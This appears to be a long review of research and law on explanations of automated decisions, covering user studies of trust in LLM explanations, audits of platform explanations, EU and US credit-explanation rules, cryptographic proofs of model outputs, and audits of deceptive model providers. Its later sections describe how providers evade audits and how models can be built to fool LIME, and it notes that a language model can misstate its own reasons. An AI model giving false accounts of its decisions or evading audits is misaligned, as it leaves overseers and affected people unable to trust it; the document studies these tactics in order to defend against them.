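*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested people who had no practical way to check the answers they were shown. The participants were five groups of 25 high-school graduates, and the answers were to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the recall and accuracy that the paper reports.

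| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The paper concludes that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but its figures support only part of this. One-sided arguments led people to accept more wrong answers, but they increased acceptance of right answers by more, so people's judgments became slightly more accurate. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest in the group that received no explanation, at 47.3%.

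Each acceptance figure comes from about 100 judgments, so a difference of five points could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives some support to showing people arguments on both sides, the only condition that clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers compared with giving no explanation. It doesn't establish that one-sided explanations are worse than none.

Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of an answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation, either text from a language model or a heat map of the image. They could change their answer each time.

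| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but the explanation increased their confidence without further improving their accuracy. Hong and Roth found a similar result when they asked volunteers to predict GPT-4's behaviour.

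In a second experiment with the same kind of puzzle, Cohen and colleagues gave separate groups of 20 people different kinds of help. When the AI was wrong, people who read a language model's explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer. The differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant.

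### When checking an explanation is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, rather than simply deferring to anything that comes with a reason. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking it. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

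The experiments involved 731 people in total and used mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its route through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance. Solving such a maze takes a long time, but following a highlighted line is fairly quick. When the AI described its route in words such as "left, up, right", over-reliance was no lower than with no explanation, because participants had to trace each step themselves.

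The researchers then made the mistakes even easier to see by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, but the result suggests that people don't follow an AI when they can plainly see that it is wrong.

In another experiment, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze was worth 50 cents than when it was worth one cent.

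*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) draws a similar conclusion from earlier research. It compares a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science, which is evidence that makes a solution easy to check even when the solution was hard to find. A path through a maze is one example. But explanations of predictions about reoffending or disease usually list the important inputs, which doesn't show whether the prediction is right. The paper warns that these explanations can lead users to trust the AI when it is wrong.

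An experiment with logic questions provides more recent evidence that explanations can help. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI answered six of the ten correctly. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw an explanation by ChatGPT-5, an explanation by a human expert, or the AI's estimate of how likely each option was to be correct.

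| What came with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Likelihood of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people use its right answers and correct its wrong ones. This is a better result than the experiments on other tasks would suggest, and better than Vasconcelos and colleagues expected for reading questions, where checking an explanation can take about as much effort as answering the question. This may be because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to test the argument. Participants also rated ChatGPT-5's explanations as clearer than the expert's. However, each group had only 20 people, and even with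 ChatGPT-5's explanations, participants left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

Designers can also force people to think harder, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. In an earlier study described by Vasconcelos and colleagues, such methods led people to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more right ones. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its explanations by asking customers which ones they trusted would have picked a version that led to worse performance.

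The loan applicant is more like the law students than the people in the maze experiments, who could check the AI's claim against visible walls that the AI didn't control. The applicant has nothing like that to check the AI's claim against.

### Volunteers with little at stake

Visser and colleagues discuss an influential definition under which trust matters only when a person has something to lose. Most participants in these experiments risked very little. Woodcock and colleagues paid people £1.45 to watch a chatbot diagnose an illness they didn't have. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid most of their participants $4 for 20 minutes of mazes. The law students' decisions had no effect on whether anyone went to jail. People who have just been refused a loan might read an explanation more sceptically, and the effect of the 50-cent bonus suggests that higher stakes make people more careful.

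Most of the experiments were also short, which limits what they can show about people who use the same system for years. A doctor who follows up her patients may learn when to ignore a diagnostic program. Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't tell participants during the main task whether their answers were right, so that participants' opinions of the AI wouldn't change. Someone who applies for a single loan gets no such feedback either, so the short experiments may be a reasonable guide for her case.

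More care would have helped many of the people who accepted a wrong exit from a maze, because they could have found the mistake. It would have helped the law students much less, because they could already take as long as they liked and the misleading rules did not mention race or gender.

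## Explanations given by deployed services and tested in law

Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote the explanations that misled their law students. It is harder to find out whether companies mislead real customers, because researchers must learn the true reason for a decision before they can judge the reason the company gave. They have found ways to do this for advertisements and video recommendations. For credit decisions, an Austrian lawsuit provides rare evidence of what a provider told someone and how that compared with the facts.

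### What Facebook and TikTok told their users

In 2018, Andreou and colleagues tested the explanations that Facebook gave to users who clicked "Why am I seeing this ad?". They placed ads aimed at volunteers who had installed a browser extension, then compared Facebook's explanations with the targeting characteristics they had chosen.

Facebook's explanations of its ads were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Apart from basic facts such as age and location, Facebook named at most one of the characteristics the advertiser had chosen, so it never fully explained an ad aimed at people with two particular interests. It also tended to name the more common one, so an advertiser could hide its targeting of a sensitive interest by adding a widespread one, such as music. Some explanations named characteristics the advertiser hadn't chosen.

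Facebook had an exact record of each advertiser's choices, so it could have listed them all without solving any technical problem. It has since changed the feature, so the study is now mainly evidence of what a large company was willing to present as an explanation.

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou published a similar audit of TikTok's video explanations in 2024. They used automated accounts, so they knew what each account had done. TikTok's reasons were generic, and some didn't fit the account's behaviour. This result may also be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings stayed valid only for a short time.

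Researchers can't easily test lenders this way. Anyone can buy an advertisement or open a TikTok account, but a loan application requires a real person with a credit history, and the lender keeps its scoring rules secret.

### A refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from giving her further details.

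The company had told CK a score and said that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic facts about her. In October 2019, a federal court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. That decision became final, but the company gave her no further information. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city refused because it thought the company had already met its obligation.

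CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert said that the company should give her at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

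The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's explanation was false. The information the company gave CK showed very good credit standing, yet its actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. She could notice this because the explanation didn't fit the decision. The provider in the bouncer problem, by contrast, always gives a reason that would have produced the decision the person received. If the company had sent CK a plausible account of a poor score, she would have had no contradiction to show the court.

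### What the Court of Justice decided

The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, required. It warned that the right to an explanation would be useless if people could not verify the explanations they received, because any company could give incorrect ones.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from this duty. Providing only a formula or a detailed account of every step is not sufficient, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

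The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the company must also show which data it used. Under the ruling, the toy bank's letter about an income of 2 should therefore be inadequate, because it doesn't mention the applicant's postcode. However, she wouldn't know that the letter had omitted it.

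The ruling gives her no general right to the material she would need to check whether the explanation is accurate. The Vienna court had asked directly whether an explanation must contain enough information for the recipient to do this. The Court of Justice considered the question together with others, and its answer requires the explanation to be true and intelligible but does not require that the recipient be able to verify it. A different part of the same article lets her check the personal data that the company holds about her.

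These aims can conflict. Most recipients couldn't read the formula, which is why the Court wouldn't accept it as an explanation on its own, but an expert helping CK could have used it with her data to recalculate the score. A short description in plain language is easier for her to understand but harder for the expert to test.

### Letting an authority see the secret

Under the Court's ruling, a company that thinks the required information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion.

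A check by a supervisory authority could partly replace the recipient's own. Supervisory authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, and their staff have a duty of secrecy. An authority with the formula, the data and the score could redo the calculation. But the Court asks the authority to decide how much to disclose and doesn't expressly tell it to test whether the explanation is true, although the Vienna court had raised that possibility.

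The GDPR also allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover for violating the right of access. Whether such fines deter false explanations depends on how likely a company is to be caught. CK had a favourable order from the authority, a final court judgment and a visible contradiction, but she was still in litigation more than five years after that judgment. Her case then had to go back to Vienna because the Court of Justice only interprets the law. Few people would pursue a contract worth €120 a year for so long.

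One case can't show how companies usually respond, and later claimants will benefit from the ruling. In March 2025, Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the financial services trade body to draw its members' attention to people's rights of access in credit scoring.

### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone who considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, the article also covers decisions that a person makes with the help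 of a system's output.

This right, set out in Article 86, appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date under Article 113. In July 2026, the EU postponed some of the Act's rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set the main duties for them. For uses such as credit and employment, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027. The amendment didn't postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86.

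However, the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that define them aren't yet in force. A bank could argue that nobody can use Article 86 against it until December 2027. The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030, but a private lender might avoid the Act for years by keeping an old model.

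BEUC, a European federation of consumer organisations that campaigned for the right to explanation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 requires clear and meaningful explanations but has no provision on evidence that would let the recipient test them. The GDPR may also change. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, proposed amendments to it were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect.

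### American credit notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses a credit application to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be ones the lender actually used, and it can't just say that she failed to reach the required score.

These reasons can still give very little detail. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone. The lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. Such a notice is as hard to contradict as the explanation "your income counted most".

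The commentary also accepts different ways of choosing the principal reasons from a scoring system. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. As with SHAP, the choice of comparison group can hide a factor. If the people who only just pass at the toy bank all live in the applicant's postcode area, she falls short of them only on income, and the bank needn't list postcode in the notice. Scoring people by postcode might break other laws, but she couldn't learn from such a notice that the bank did so.

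Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report to refuse an applicant must tell her which agency supplied it. She can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. But Stewart (2026) points out in *Beyond Explanation* that an applicant refused because of a high debt-to-income ratio still can't confirm that the lender calculated the ratio correctly, find out whether removing a disputed debt would change the decision, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

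### Why a true explanation may not be grounds for reversal

If the toy bank obeys the strictest of these rules, it truthfully tells the applicant that it used her income and postcode, and that it would have lent to her with an income of 2. This tells her how to get a loan in future, but it helps her much less if she thinks the refusal was a mistake and wants the bank to reverse it.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define this second aim by the lender's own standards. A lender chooses a threshold τ and intends to lend when

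P(applicant repays | her true details) > τ

In practice, a lender uses a model's estimate of the probability that an applicant will repay, along with whatever details are in its records. The applicant can challenge a refusal if the true probability and the true details would have led to a loan. She has a stronger ground if she would in fact have repaid, although nobody can observe that when the lender decides.

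Freiesleben and colleagues prove that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors don't establish either ground, even for someone whose intuitions about sensible lending are correct. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and says it would have lent to her if she earned £30,100. Two such similar people should get the same decision, so the bank must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake might be lending to the person who earns £30,100.

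LIME provides still weaker evidence. It might show that asking for a larger loan would raise the applicant's estimated chance of repaying, which seems absurd. If LIME fits the model closely enough, this result shows that some of the model's estimates for applications like hers are wrong, but the correct estimates could still all be below the approval threshold. Most models make errors somewhere, so a bank can admit to errors on applications like hers and keep its decision.

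### Evidence that could change a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should carry more weight with a lender. The simplest is an error in the lender's records. If the records still show a debt that the applicant has repaid, she can correct them and ask for the model to be run again. If the model's answer changes, the lender has to reverse the refusal or admit that it doesn't trust its model. The applicant needs to see the data the model used and be able to run it on a few alternative inputs.

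A loan applicant might also have relevant facts that the model didn't use. Similarly, a student whose work is flagged by cheating-detection software could show earlier drafts or the document's version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when predictions are as good as the available information allows, adding information never increases the expected number of mistakes. This gives the lender a good reason to listen, but the lender usually has no model that includes the new facts, so the applicant has to persuade a person that they matter.

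The third kind of evidence comes from other models that the lender could just as well have used. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start it off, and equally accurate models can disagree about one person. If the lender chose its model at random from such a group, then

P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share that accept her, share that refuse her)

Suppose 60 out of 100 models reject a loan applicant and 40 accept her. If she should get the loan, 60 models are wrong, and if she shouldn't, 40 are. Either way, a model chosen at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong.

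Freiesleben and colleagues think that disagreement of this kind can make a decision indefensible, but it seems a better reason for a review than for a reversal. The 40% is the risk of choosing a model in this way, before anyone knows which answer the chosen model gave. If refusal was correct, the 40 models that accepted her were wrong and the bank's model was right. The split still shows that the bank had little basis for treating the result as certain, and a human reviewer would have good reason to look again.

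All this evidence would come from the lender or depend on its cooperation. A bank could, for example, train only models that agree with one another, so Freiesleben and colleagues recommend drawing the models at random, without regard to the individual's data. They leave open who should provide the evidence when the two sides have opposing interests. They also say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to such evidence, since it lets them express their point of view and requires companies to reduce errors. The 2025 ruling did not recognize such rights.

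### Repairing counterfactuals for people who want to object

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use a lower standard. They ask whether an explanation shows a serious enough possibility of error to require a review. Some counterfactuals work very well by this standard. For example, a rejected candidate who is told "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" has an immediate reason to object.

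A company is unlikely to volunteer that sentence. Like Bob, the lender who refused Alice, it can choose to mention only changes that people can make. Huang and Grote conclude that one counterfactual explanation will rarely help someone both object to a decision and get a better one next time.

Giving everyone all the relevant counterfactuals would quickly become unmanageable, because characteristics have to be tested in combination as well as one at a time. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. If each characteristic has two possible values, three characteristics give 7 possible changes and ten give 1,023.

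The right counterfactual can also depend on facts that only the applicant knows. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. It would have helped Behm to learn that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would also have needed to connect the result with his condition and show that the condition didn't affect his work. He had earlier job reports that could support this, but another candidate with the same result might not.

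Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to reveal plain mistakes. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records give the wrong ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual about her savings would not reveal the error, but one about the ratio would, because she could see that she already met the condition. The bank would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

Huang and Grote propose letting people choose the questions. An applicant could ask the model a limited number of counterfactual questions, so Behm could ask about his test result and then about his race. The organisation would provide a model card, a short document about how the model works and performs, which could list the inputs that usually matter most. Case workers with legal and statistical knowledge would help people decide what to ask, as a doctor asks about habits a patient hadn't thought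 to mention.

This takes the choice of explanation away from the provider, but it has drawbacks. Unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people, so the number of questions has to be limited, which makes it easier to miss the important one. Case workers are expensive. People who learn how a model decides may also adjust their applications to suit it, and Huang and Grote note that those who are already privileged are best placed to do so. They leave open what level of these drawbacks is acceptable.

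### Explanation and evidence in 168 cases

Stewart looked for the same distinction in 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in areas such as employment, housing, credit and public benefits. The cases came from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. Stewart recorded how much evidence challengers had obtained about each system, and counted a challenge as successful if it led to a judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

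| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate among finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six cases that failed despite full access were against online platforms. Stewart attributes this to Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, which left the claimants without a remedy even when they had evidence.

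The quality of the provider's explanation made almost no difference. Among people with access to evidence, the success rate was 94% both for those who had received a detailed explanation and for those who had received none. All four cases with a detailed explanation but no access to evidence failed.

These figures can't show that access to evidence causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers take on cases they expect to win, and a strong case may make evidence easier to obtain. The definition of partial access makes this problem worse. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases are more likely to be able to do. One person did all the coding, and the paper's tables give both 10 and 12 as the number of cases without access that failed. The finding about explanations is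 suggestive but is based on only four cases.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup over software that rejected older applicants. According to the complaint, a rejected applicant applied again with the same details but a later date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. She learned more from this test than she would have from any letter about her qualifications. The company settled for $365,000.

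Stewart wants to give everyone a lawful way to do this, called counterfactual interrogation. Within 30 days of a harmful decision, the person could ask for access to a test system and submit up to 50 altered inputs. The test system would have to run the same version of the model that made the decision, and would return scores without revealing how the model works. In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives 58-year-old Maria a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The employer then has to justify the difference, or she can appeal with the result as evidence.

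Maria doesn't need to believe the employer's stated reasons. If none of her changes makes a difference, the decision in her own case probably didn't depend on the things she tried. She still has to trust that the test version behaves like the real one. An employer could program the test version to ignore graduation years, much as Slack and colleagues built models that gave harmless answers to LIME's invented cases. Stewart proposes surprise inspections, compulsory records of how the system handles tests, and penalties for treating tests differently from real applications. Maria couldn't make these checks herself, because they require access to the system that made the decision.

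## Cryptographic proofs, audits and interpretable models as substitutes for trust

Maria could change her graduation year and see her score rise, but she had to trust that the employer's test system ran the same model that had rejected her. Cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs can remove the need for that trust. They let a company show that a result came from a model it had fixed in advance, without revealing the model.

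### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic commitment lets the toy bank fix its formula without revealing it. The bank writes its two weights and its cut-off (2, 3 and 4) in a file and adds a long random number. It then runs the file through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string of characters that nobody knows how to turn back into the file, and publishes the string. The commitment is binding, because the bank can't find a different formula that produces the same string. It is also hiding, because outsiders can't recover the formula from the string. The random number stops them from trying likely formulas until one matches.

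A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Anna wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. He holds the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. If she gets all 20 right, her friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

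The bank would prove the statement "I know a model that matches the published commitment and gives this applicant this score." The proof system must be complete, meaning that an honest bank can always convince the applicant, and sound, meaning that a dishonest bank has only a negligible chance of convincing her of a false statement. It must also be zero-knowledge, meaning that she learns nothing about the model except that the statement is true.

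The proof can be much shorter than the calculation. Software turns every step of the calculation into an equation, then combines the equations into a claim that two polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so if the claim is false, checking one random point from an enormous range will almost certainly reveal the error. A hash function can choose the point, so the bank can produce the whole proof without a conversation like Anna's.

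### Proving a LIME explanation

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, applied these techniques to LIME. They accepted the case that Bordt and colleagues had made against explanations in adversarial contexts, and asked how much of the problem cryptography could solve. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Before anyone applies, the bank commits to its model's weights and to a secret random number. It also publishes LIME's settings or commits to them.
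2. The applicant sends her details, along with a random number of her own.
3. The bank adds the two random numbers and uses the sum to generate the variants of her application that LIME needs.
4. The bank runs the model on her application and on every variant, and fits LIME's linear model to the results.
5. It sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof that it did all this correctly with the committed model.
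6. Her computer checks the proof.

LIME can give different explanations for different random variants, so a bank that controlled the random numbers could rerun LIME until it got an explanation it liked. In this protocol, the bank fixes its number before it sees the applicant's, and she picks hers without knowing the bank's, so neither can steer the result.

Fitting the linear model inside a proof would be slow, so the bank proves only that its coefficients are close to the best possible. LIME is meant to find the coefficients with the smallest error, and a related calculation, called the dual problem, gives a lower bound on that error. If the error of the bank's coefficients is only slightly above the bound, no other coefficients could do much better, so nobody has to repeat the search.

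For neural networks explained with standard LIME, each proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was no larger than 13 KB. Each explanation used 300 variants. The networks had two layers of 16 units, so they had only hundreds of weights, while a language model has billions. Yadav and colleagues also tested random forests of five or six trees. The data came from the Adult dataset and two credit datasets with about 20 inputs each.

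Another version is for applicants who are far from the cut-off. All the variants of such an application may get the same decision, which leaves LIME with nothing to explain. This version first finds a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the model there. Its proofs took 4.85 minutes, compared with 1.17 minutes for the same kind of LIME without the search.

### What the proof leaves open

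The applicant no longer has to trust the bank's arithmetic. Provided that everyone sees the same published commitment, the bank can't use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or switch models for particular people. This defeats the attack in the bouncer problem, where the provider explains an invented model.

Proving that an explanation was computed correctly doesn't make the model fair. A bank could commit to a model like those of Slack and colleagues, which discriminate against real people but give harmless answers on LIME's invented cases. LIME's explanation would then be misleading, and the bank could still prove that it was computed correctly. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that preventing it would take a proof of how the bank trained the model. Such proofs are becoming faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for language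 models with up to 13 billion parameters, not counting the time needed to commit to their weights. But these times are for a single challenge with 512 tokens, or pieces of words, and a complete training run involves far more text.

A correct LIME explanation may also be uninformative, since it describes a curved model only near the applicant's case. The bank still chose LIME over SHAP, and it also chose how wide a neighbourhood to sample and how many inputs to report. The commitment stops it from changing these choices to suit each applicant, but it could have picked the most convenient ones before it committed. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the method and its settings for all lenders.

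The proof also doesn't verify the applicant's details. In this protocol she supplies them herself, but a real lender would add data from a credit agency. If those data are wrong, the bank can still prove that it calculated her score correctly from them.

The same cryptography might help people more if companies applied it to a model's answers instead of to LIME explanations. Maria's employer could attach a proof to each answer from its test system, showing that the committed model had produced it. She would then know that her higher score as a 2011 graduate came from the model that had rejected her. Each answer requires one run of the model, whereas a LIME explanation requires about 300.

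### Proofs for language models

Proving a single answer from a large language model has become considerably faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes for a model with up to 13 billion parameters. By November 2026, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, had proved a run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds. The proof used one graphics processor and cost about 6.4 cents, and one processor core could check it in 19 seconds.

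These proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so they suit models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. According to Solberg, it can handle a model with 400.7 billion parameters, but only 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default each proof checks a single generated token.

Both systems generate proofs for a whole-number version of the model. Ordinary language models use rounded decimals, and the rounding varies with the hardware and with how many requests the computer handles together, so there is no single correct result to prove. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The proofs would apply to a bank's decisions only if the bank used the whole-number version to make them.

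Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects to this substitution and proposes checking random samples of the original calculation instead. This gives a weaker guarantee, because with the default settings a provider could skip almost half of the work and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth would take about 6.6 times as much proving.

Anchuri and colleagues also use sampling. The provider commits to the value of every unit in the network during a run. The checker picks an output unit at random, recalculates its value from the units that feed into it, then picks one of those at random and repeats the process back to the input. This takes milliseconds, but it reveals some of the model's internal values. Its main guarantee is only that it detects a model that behaves quite differently from the promised one.

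Any of these methods could show that a bank's language model wrote a refusal letter. Solberg's proof also covers the model's random choices, which come from a seed the provider doesn't control, so a bank couldn't generate ten letters and send the most convenient one. The proof would still not show that the reasons in the letter were true, because a language model can give a false account of its own decision even if no one interferes.

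Proving a LIME explanation of such a model is still expensive. At Solberg's rates, proving the model's outputs for 300 variants of a 4,096-token application would take nearly eight hours and cost about $19, not including any proof of the LIME calculation itself.

### Testing the model directly

Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner who can query a model to test it directly and ignore the explanations. Even checking whether an explanation is related to the model takes queries, and the examiner learns more by using those queries to measure how often the model accepts members of each group. They give the same advice to an examiner who has the source code and training data and can run further tests, such as retraining the model with other settings.

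With the toy bank, for example, two queries that differ only in postcode expose what the bank could keep out of a thousand letters.

But an honest explanation can save the examiner much work. Suppose the examiner knows that the bank uses a weighted sum, but sees only its decisions. The nearest case to the applicant's that would get a loan has an income higher by 4/13 and a postcode higher by 6/13. These changes are in the ratio 2 to 3, the same as the weights, so this one counterfactual reveals the inputs' relative weights. Without it, the examiner would have to search for the cut-off along each input separately. Locating it to within a thousandth of an input's range takes about ten queries, so 20 inputs would take about 200.

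This works only if the counterfactual is the nearest one, and a bank with something to hide has no reason to provide the nearest one. Ignoring explanations is therefore good advice when nobody can verify them, but weaker advice when they come with a proof.

The advice also depends on the model's owner answering the examiner's queries honestly.

### Providers that deceive auditors

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta found out which keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches, and deleted the advertisements that came up, so the regulators saw a cleaner platform than Meta's users did.

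A lender can cheat in a similar way by changing a few answers. Suppose an auditor submits applications from 200 men and 200 women, and the gap between their acceptance rates is one percentage point above the permitted limit. Changing one answer moves that group's rate by half a point, so the lender can pass by changing two answers out of 400.

The auditor can set traps by including cases whose true results it already knows, perhaps because it obtained them earlier as an ordinary customer. With five such cases, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised, the auditor would catch the lender only about 2% of the time.

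Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the lender which of its answers the auditor checks. The lender must first decide many more cases than the auditor will check, say 2,000, and commit to the results. The auditor then reads 400 of them by private information retrieval, a technique for looking up an entry without revealing which one. The lender arranges its answers in a grid. The auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 for the column it wants and a 0 for every other column. The lender multiplies the grid by this list, which it cannot decrypt, and the auditor decrypts the result to get its column. A lookup in a gigabyte of answers takes about 0.12 seconds.

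The lender now has to make the whole set look fair, and to leave a margin in case the auditor's 400 cases happen to look worse than the rest. Godinot and colleagues prove a formula for how many changes are enough to pass with a given probability, which gives 220 changes for a 95% chance in this example. The formula is cautious, and a lender could probably manage with fewer. If the lender accepts about half of each group, a standard sampling calculation suggests about 84. Both figures assume that the permitted gap is wide enough to leave room for the margin.

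| | Answers changed | Chance that five traps catch the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Lender knows which cases count | 2 of 400 | 2% |
| Hidden cases, standard sampling calculation | 84 of 2,000 | 16% |
| Hidden cases, formula from the proof | 220 of 2,000 | 37% |

In their experiments on credit, criminal justice and hate speech data, hiding the cases often roughly doubled the auditor's chance of detecting manipulation. The real improvement may be smaller because they used the cautious formula. When the smaller group made up 8% of the data, the auditor rarely caught the manipulation, even with 50 traps.

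A lender can also behave well during the audit and change its model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage this can do if the new model must give the same answers as before on the audited cases. They prove that the gap between groups can grow by at least

(N − B) / s

where N is the number of decisions that the company would reverse to make the gap as large as possible, B is the number of cases the auditor checks, and s is the size of the larger group.

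Suppose a bank accepts half of 500 men and half of 500 women. To favour men as much as possible, it would accept the other 250 men and refuse the 250 women it had accepted, changing 500 decisions in total (N = 500). Even if the auditor picks the most useful cases to check, the bank can still open a gap of 80 percentage points when the auditor checks 100 cases, or 20 points when the auditor checks 400.

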